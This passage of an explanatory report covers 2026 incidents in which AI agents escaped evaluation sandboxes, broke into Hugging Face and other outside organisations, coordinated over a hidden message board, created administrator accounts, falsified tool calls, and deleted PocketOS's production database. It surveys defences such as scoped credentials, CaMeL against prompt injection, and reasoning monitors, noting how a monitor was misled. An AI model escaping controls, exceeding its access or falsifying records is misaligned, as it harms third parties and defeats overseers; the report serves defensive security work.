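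Hugging Face has a stronger case that the attack was unforeseeable, because it had no reason to expect one from OpenAI's agents and had no part in running the test. But it had reason to expect malicious uploads, since it processes files from anyone with an account. In its disclosure, Hugging Face describes data processing as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". It could have decided beforehand what a compromised worker would be able to reach, even without knowing which dataset would compromise one.

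## Limiting what a compromised agent can damage

An operator can assume that one of its agents is already compromised and work out how much damage it could do, as Hugging Face could have done for its workers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, offers two measures of this damage. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish before somebody else has to make a decision.

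OpenAI considers the harm from a coding agent contained before it reaches production if the agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it. The harm is contained only if the automated checks on the draft run without production credentials.

### Credentials for one task

How much damage a misused credential can do depends on what it permits and how long it works. OpenAI therefore advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared keys, and to issue credentials for a single task instead. For the agent that fixes the date bug, this could work as follows:

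1. The developer's request creates a task token, which ties the job to the developer, the agent and a stated purpose.
2. When the agent is ready to submit its branch, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can only add a branch to that one repository. It expires after, say, fifteen minutes.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the credential. The agent's request contains a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential if it approves the request.
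4. The repository makes its own check, and refuses if the agent tries to merge the branch or open another project.

Docker's sandboxes handle keys much as in step 3. A proxy on the user's machine recognises requests to a known service and replaces whatever the agent supplied with the user's key. This might also have prevented the Cowork leak, in which a malicious file supplied an attacker's key, because the files would have gone to the user's account instead.

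Keeping a key outside the sandbox stops the agent from copying it, but the agent can still use it through the proxy until the run ends. The proxy therefore has to check what each request does as well as where it goes. The key can also leak to the agent if a service repeats it in a reply. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists a technique called "bearer reflection", which appears to mean this.

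Expiry stops someone from using a key they find after it has lapsed. On 9 July, OpenAI's package repository issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any run needed. But expiry does little against an agent that acts at once, because it can delete a database within fifteen minutes.

An operator also needs to be able to cancel credentials early. OpenAI recommends that suspending an agent block new credentials, end its sessions and alert the services it was using. This works best if each agent has its own identity. When OpenAI's agents all shared one repository credential, the company couldn't cancel it for one agent without cutting off the rest.

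Even a narrow credential can allow actions the operator didn't intend. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. If the vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, the payment would go through, even though nobody had asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI suggests requiring separate approval for new commitments.

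### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The main source for the incident is the PocketOS founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the product, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had stored the token there for managing web domains, but it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

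The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as Anthropic conceded about its July incidents. But nothing in either company's account suggests an attacker, so the deletion was probably a mistake.

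Railway and Crane disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. He admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

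Crane's claim is too strong, but it is partly right. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that are limited by where they work, but none that are limited to one kind of operation. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even a token restricted to production might have been able to delete the production database.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could change their minds, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to backups. It also recovered the deleted data, as Tom's Hardware reported. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss", which was accurate only until the recovery.

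OpenAI's agents needed several new software flaws to reach Hugging Face's production systems. The PocketOS agent reached the live system without any, because it could read a token that worked on both the test and live systems.

### Separate accounts, networks and backups

If a company has separate accounts for testing and production, a token from the test account can't be used to access live data, even if an agent tries to delete it by mistake. The production token must also stay off every machine where a test agent runs. PocketOS had a staging environment, but it gave little protection because the agent could read a file containing a token for the whole account.

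Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. Suppose a company has 40 services that can all contact one another. An agent that takes over one can attack the other 39. If the company divides the services into eight groups of five and blocks traffic between groups, the agent can attack only the other four in its group.

A service that is allowed to contact every segment defeats segmentation. At Hugging Face, the credential for one access-management tool let agents list about 54 destinations in other clusters. The operator should therefore apply the strictest limits to the few services that connect segments, including tools for deployment, monitoring and backup.

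Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't alter them. The live system should be able to add new backups but not change or delete old ones, and a separate account should control when old backups expire. Crane complained that Railway's backups were "in the same blast radius as the original." Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them.

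How much a company loses also depends on how often it makes backups. If it makes one every 24 hours, a deletion destroys up to 24 hours of changes, and 12 hours on average. Railway's delay can prevent even that loss if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, as Crane did almost immediately. An agent that changed a few prices could go unnoticed for weeks, so the company also needs to keep some backups from before the damage began.

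Restoring a database doesn't retrieve copies of private data that the agent has disclosed. Limits on what the agent can read and send matter more for this kind of damage.

### How much several layers help

Operators use several layers of protection so that an agent has to get past all of them. Suppose there are three layers and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01³ of runs, or one in a million.

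If 10% of the failures share a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as a stolen administrator account that controls them all, this happens in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of runs. The operator can then expect about 10 breaches in 10,000 runs, a thousand times as many as if the layers failed independently, even though each layer is as reliable as before.

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly lower this figure, but halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve it. An operator in this position should first check whether its layers share an account, a piece of software, or a trusted service.

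The calculation still assumes that each run starts afresh, which is false if agents search for flaws and share them. Once one agent has found a way through the first layer and told the others, that layer may fail in nearly every later run. With two layers still working, the expected number of breaches in 10,000 runs rises from 0.01 to 1 (10,000 × 0.01²), even if their failures are independent. With only one still working, it rises to 100.

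Agents can get past several independent controls one at a time if what they discover still works later. OpenAI argues that a group of agents must get past all the controls "simultaneously", but its own incident suggests that this is too optimistic. Agents found the Hugging Face users' tokens on 10 July and used one the next day, and on 19 July other agents used key material that earlier agents had left behind. Replacing credentials and clearing stores between runs prevents agents from using earlier discoveries, and pausing the runs when a control fails gives the operator time to repair it.

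### How OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt their isolation

Before July, OpenAI's research environment restricted network access separately from the containers that ran agents' code. The rules were stricter for some tasks than others, because some needed web pages or packages. OpenAI says it balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

On 20 July it required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment and at first denied all outbound network access. The permanent design is more selective. It assumes that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised, and applies the strictest rules to high-risk or untrusted code:

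- **The host.** The code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **The network.** One set of controls works at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster, where agents' code should be unable to change it.
- **The internet.** The code may have no direct connection and no indirect one through another system. The exception is a service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks.
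- **Supporting services.** No service that agents can still reach may offer an easier way out.

The rules for supporting services matter most for preventing a repeat of the July incident. When OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the agent on 9 July, it went through the package repository instead. A second set of network controls wouldn't have stopped it if both sets had let the repository connect to the internet. The design therefore prohibits indirect access.

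The cached-page service is the remaining weak point, because many sandboxes may depend on it. OpenAI also lets other research workloads, case by case, use it to fetch live pages. If agents could compromise the service through a request for a cached page, they might gain its internet access, as happened with the repository. Separate copies of the service for cached and live pages would reduce this risk, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it has them.

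Anthropic did most of its comparable work before the July incidents. From early April 2026, its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

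Besides blocking outbound traffic by default, Anthropic retired some shared internal services and cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These checks make it harder for an agent on the same network to get into a service, but they don't help if the agent has taken over a service that the others trust.

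OpenAI and Anthropic are making similar changes, though OpenAI describes its network layers in more detail and Anthropic puts more weight on reducing permanent access. Anthropic's experience also shows that a thorough redesign can leave out the systems where incidents happen. Its July incidents took place in environments that a partner ran, and Anthropic admits that its effort had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by third parties.

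### Limiting combinations of powers

Some designs allow each of an agent's powers individually but prevent dangerous combinations of them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three powers that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it read the private data and send it out.

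Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of such attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Against such a product, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trifecta concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes or corrupts something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts it to include damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

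- **A:** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. For example, a travel assistant may search the web and use the customer's details (A and B), but must ask before booking anything. A web research agent may send requests anywhere (A and C) if its browser holds no private data or saved logins. An internal coding agent may change production systems (B and C) if it reads only material from trusted authors.

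The rule is easy to apply, and it removes the most direct route for prompt injection. But applying it to each session separately is not enough for agents that can write state, because a poisoned memory can carry instructions from a session that reads web pages to a later one with access to private data. The two sessions together then have all three properties, even though each one satisfies the rule. To prevent this, the operator has to treat the memory as untrusted input in the later session.

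Meta also says that a prompt injection would have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without access to sensitive data or systems. That may be true for the agent's operator, but such an agent can still harm other people. In the UK AISI's tests, agents with open internet access tried to insert malicious code into someone else's project, which didn't require any of AISI's secrets.

The PocketOS agent seems to have followed the rule. It could access and change a sensitive system, but neither company reports that the agent had read anything untrustworthy. Meta says the rule isn't enough to protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and this case involved both. An operator who follows the rule still needs narrow credentials and backups.

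### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

Information-flow designs are more precise. They let an agent have all three properties but control how untrusted data can affect its actions. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three parts: a privileged model that plans the task, a quarantined model that handles untrusted data and has no tools, and an interpreter that runs the plan.

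Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model receives the request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result to the colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program is already fixed.

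The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. For example, if the program took the colleague's address from the notes, a policy could forbid sending private data to that address. CaMeL applies something like Biba's integrity rule inside a single agent, because low-integrity data cannot change the plan.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a system of three agents, each of which used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The first two agents handled an instruction planted in the database as data, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the request as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The paper's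 remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately.

Several papers have measured how these designs affect attacks and usefulness. *SPA* (2026) adds information-flow control to an agent that keeps data between requests. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences, including CaMeL, on several models. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a less restrictive design of its own.

| Source | Comparison | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
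|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Without and with CaMeL, average of five models | 21.6 percentage points lower with CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.2% |
| *SPA* | Without and with information-flow control | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini without and with CaMeL | 66.7% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 0.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw and CaMeL | 59 of 97 → 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 with CaMeL |

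Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and the attack rates on MultiAgentDojo, which they built to measure both attacks and usefulness. CaMeL also completed substantially fewer tasks on MultiAgentDojo. Multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining attacks, and its completion rate on AssetOpsBench was a further 3.2 percentage points lower on average.

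The protection is impressive, but the loss of usefulness is large. It is far larger than *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* suggests in crediting CaMeL with "comparable task performance". Some of the loss may come from poor documentation. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what form each tool's output will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tools' descriptions to get reasonable performance.

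More capable models lose less performance under CaMeL. The two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. But CaMeL could add little protection for these models on MultiAgentDojo, because even without it, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against concluding that such models are immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in other tests.

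CaMeL's policy checks seem to account for much of its security, but also for much of its failure to complete tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a rerun of CaMeL without the checks let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that its own system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security without this loss, so the tradeoff may be avoidable. Because that result comes from Randori's developers, independent replication would make it more convincing.

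One kind of attack may defeat all of these designs. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's instruction in that document is also part of what the user asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems failed on much the same few cases, and describes this as a limit of the whole approach.

CaMeL is also less suited to jobs that can't be fully planned beforehand. The agent fixing the date bug, for example, learns that a library is missing only when the tests fail. CaMeL also assumes that the planning model will act as the operator intends. It would do little to stop a model that pursues its own task recklessly, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because that model would write the harmful step into the plan itself.

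### The cost of tight isolation

The usual objection to strict limits is that they make agents useless or that users switch them off. CaMeL's results support the first claim. The second also has some support, because convenience has repeatedly shaped how people set up agents. PocketOS's token had full access because that was the easiest kind to create. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses classifiers to screen actions instead of asking the user each time, the default for several Claude Code plans (Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

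A strict control can therefore protect less than a milder one if more users turn it off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict control blocks 99% of harmful actions but 30% of users turn it off, while a milder one blocks 80% and everyone keeps it on. If all users face the same risk, the strict control blocks about 69% of harmful actions overall (0.7 × 99%). It blocks more than the milder one only if fewer than about 19% of users turn it off.

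An employer can lock the setting, as OpenAI does internally for Codex's riskiest mode. This helps, but employees who can't get their work done may switch to an unlocked tool.

The objection is much weaker against the measures that would have protected PocketOS. An agent can write and test code just as well when a proxy holds its keys, its token works only in staging, and deletions take effect after 48 hours. These measures take effort to set up, but afterwards an agent doing its job rarely runs into them. The objection applies more to network limits and information-flow controls, because the agent may need a page or an action that they forbid.

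It therefore seems sensible to apply the first group everywhere and keep the second for agents that could do enough damage to justify the lost work. An agent in a hacking test without the usual safeguards clearly qualifies, and so does one that reads strangers' emails and can make payments. For an agent that edits a copy of a small website, with no credentials or private data, a sandbox and a short allowlist are probably enough, and the developer is more likely to leave them on.

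## Testing the boundary, detecting breaches and stopping runs

An operator can choose strict limits and still fail to put them in place. Claude broke into outside organisations from environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that those environments were connected to the internet. Operators therefore need to test a boundary before they rely on it and notice when it fails during a run.

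### Checks before a run

Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. The most direct check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, which should fail. This check would probably have exposed the open network in the Opus 4.7 runs, where the agent's own container had a direct connection. The operator has to repeat it from every machine the agent might control, because Anthropic's research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack.

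A failed connection shows only that one route is closed. OpenAI's rebuilt package repository refused three requests for outside pages on 6 July but let an agent through on 8 July, so a tester who had made only those three requests would have approved it. A more reliable check is to list every service the sandbox can use and find out which have their own internet connection. If the repository has one, the operator should assume that an agent may find a way to use that connection.

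Anthropic also wants partners to let the model look for weaknesses under close human supervision. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that an escape leads only to another closed environment.

Evaluations can involve thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends extensive testing beforehand. Suppose each run independently has a probability p of escaping. The chance of no escapes in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tests without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. To be 95% confident that 10,000 runs would produce no more than one escape on average, the operator would need about 30,000 tests without an escape. Escape tests are good at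 finding weak boundaries, but they can't show that a boundary is strong enough for a very large evaluation. They also need to last as long as the real runs, since OpenAI's agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved. If a solution is known, the operator can run it in the finished environment, which also reveals missing files and servers that don't respond. The operator can't do this for tasks that nobody has solved, such as many of those in ExploitGym, and must either drop the hardest tasks or accept that some may be impossible.

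A task can also become impossible during a run. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. Automatically checking that the target still responded could have ended both runs before the models turned to outside systems.

Large collections of tasks are hard to maintain. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had caught some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives.

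The operator should repeat the network and escape tests whenever the configuration changes, because a sandbox that passed them once may no longer be secure. OpenAI warns that security gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. For example, one engineer might give a package repository internet access so that it can update itself, and another might later let sandboxes upload files to it. Either change could look harmless to the person making it.

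OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test its controls. Anthropic has used models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. That work did not prevent Anthropic's July incidents, which took place in a partner's environments.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
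|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The package repository had gone down, and an intruder had administrator access | Staff rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
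| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository | Staff began stopping runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

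The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which began two weeks later. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They may have thought the scanning was part of the evaluation, since it was a hacking test.

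The responders' findings also seem not to have reached the people who needed them. When OpenAI repaired the repository on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board, which responders had identified more than a week earlier. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June and the responders correctly identified the source, so of the two failures Axios describes, missing warning signs and failing to act on them, only the second applies to that day.

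On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. The delay gave the agents time to do more damage. They read 956 secrets, took over a host machine and created a new administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later.

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

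That day OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from the agents' account at an outside storage provider. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's repository. If the two companies had compared this evidence on 17 July, they might have found the connection sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have prevented the damage to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

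The Decoder points out that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Incidents found only by looking back

Anthropic discovered its four incidents only when it searched old transcripts. The earliest happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Until then, the affected organisation had no reason to change its passwords unless it had noticed the intrusion itself.

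The two companies' failures call for different remedies. OpenAI received alerts while its agents were active but did not act on them in time, so it needed better rules for responding. Anthropic needed to watch more runs as they happened. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare incidents, and it finds them only after the harm has happened. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs. If a company reviews a random 5% of its transcripts and recognises every incident it sees, the chance of finding at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 52%.

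### What each kind of monitor sees

Infrastructure logs record events such as logins, new accounts and changes to settings. They are useful for detecting an agent that has gained new powers, and the alert of 19 July came from this kind of activity. But an agent using a valid credential may look like an authorised user, and when many agents share one credential, the logs may not show which of them acted.

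Network monitors record which machines communicate, when, and how much data they send. They can detect scanning, but their records often don't show why a machine opened a connection or what an encrypted message contains. They can also attribute traffic to the wrong source. When OpenAI's repository fetched a web page for an agent, a monitor at the edge of the network would have recorded only a request from the repository. It could still have raised an alarm if it had been set to flag any request from the repository to a site other than a package registry.

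A reasoning monitor is usually another model that reads an agent's chain of thought and tool calls. It can recognise a plan before the agent carries it out, and may be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate attempt to get around a restriction. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors mainly for employees' coding agents, not for research runs. It has since extended them to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every case where a model has tools.

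These monitors depend on the model writing down what it is actually doing. Training on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its reasoning, so Anthropic tries to avoid it, but it found that it had done so accidentally in a fraction of its training runs. It also modified the monitor it uses during training so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

Agents may also tamper with the record of a run. METR estimates that about 7% of the July transcripts it examined contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. The two accounts may concern different records, but either way, operators should compare transcripts with network and infrastructure logs that agents can't change.

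In a hacking test, a monitor also needs a description of which attacks the operator has allowed, so Anthropic asks partners to provide one. Without it, the monitor might flag every attack on the assigned target or miss an attack on a third party.

OpenAI now uses activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

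### Would today's monitors have caught the incidents?

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first breach was early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. Agents had been on the internet since 8 July, but stopping them on 10 July could still have protected Hugging Face.

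The estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue. An alert that quoted an agent's plan to attack another company might have been more persuasive than one about network scanning, but the rules for responding to alerts matter at least as much as the extra warning.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its three main incidents:

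| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions during a run | Reliably caught the behaviours |
| Classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 to prevent cyber misuse | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New reasoning monitors that review transcripts afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

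The last result is the most worrying because it involves the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning of the three. The monitor relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it judged that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that looked only at the actions might have detected that the model had published a malicious package. Anthropic is trying to make the reasoning monitors harder to mislead.

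Both companies ran these tests after the incidents, when they already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and the next incident may look different. Replaying known incidents also doesn't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

False alarms matter because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a week, and five of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches all five but also flags 1% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, staff will spend about 250 hours a week on them. They may then start dismissing real alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about its training environments.

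### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The evaluation on 27 June continued because staff did not think it had to stop, but under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue.

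Pausing the run is a sensible default if it costs far less than a breach. For example, if a pause wastes $10,000 of computing and a breach would cause $5 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 0.2%. Staff can rarely establish within half an hour that the chance is lower than that.

If the same rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33, more than two hours before OpenAI's timeline records the theft of the 956 secrets. But staff didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every run of a particular evaluation, agent or type of workload.

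Thirty minutes can also be too long to wait before pausing a run. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to send the notification, so an hour could pass before a pause. The company is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond quickly.

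When Anthropic's new classifier for its evaluations detects an attempt to escape, it automatically blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts staff. Automatic stopping suits evaluations, where a false alarm usually means only repeating the run. It would be more disruptive in a product, where it could interrupt a customer's work.

Stopping the run that caused an alert may not be enough if other runs share its discoveries. OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym throughout its research environment on 19 July and blocked all new launches the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the attack. But on 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still running. An operator needs an accurate list of its running models to be sure it has stopped them all.

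### Recovery

Once the agents have stopped, the operator has to revoke any credentials they may have obtained. If it revokes them earlier, the agents may obtain new ones. After 19 July, OpenAI had to treat all 956 secrets as exposed. They included credentials for its security monitoring tool, so it also had reason to doubt that the tool was still reliable.

Responders can then remove what the agents left behind or rebuild the affected systems from trusted copies. Cleaning is quicker, but it removes only what responders find, and a single missed account could let an agent back in. If responders had a 99% chance of finding each of the 22 administrator accounts, they would have had about an 80% chance (0.99^22) of finding them all.

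OpenAI removed the access it knew about, reinstalled the compromised machines and started rebuilding the whole cluster. But rebuilding restores any weakness in the original design. OpenAI had learned this earlier, when agents reached the internet through its new repository within two days, so this time it also cut the sandboxes off from the repository.

Restarting also requires deciding which work is safe. OpenAI allows its models back into use one workload at a time, with conditions on networks, prompts and monitoring, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an improved monitor.

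### Outside reviewers and regulators

Companies investigating their own incidents have a reason to present them favourably, so outside review is useful even when nobody suspects dishonesty. In its review of OpenAI, METR read the agents' transcripts and could question nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI set the review's dates and scope, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. METR couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. It also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

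METR's work supports much of what is known about the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside test found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator that depends on a company's invitation will face this pressure.

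*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The concern is fair for the questions METR could not examine, but OpenAI twice invited METR back and gave it more data when METR pointed out gaps. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information.

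Regulators can question AI companies without being invited to. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the questions concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

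*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. On the record, the Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. If it finds a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

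Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public, than to the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

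Alabama's attorney general is investigating the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI in August, Axios reports. Officials in other states have told the company to keep its internal documents. Those documents could help explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a question outside METR's remit.
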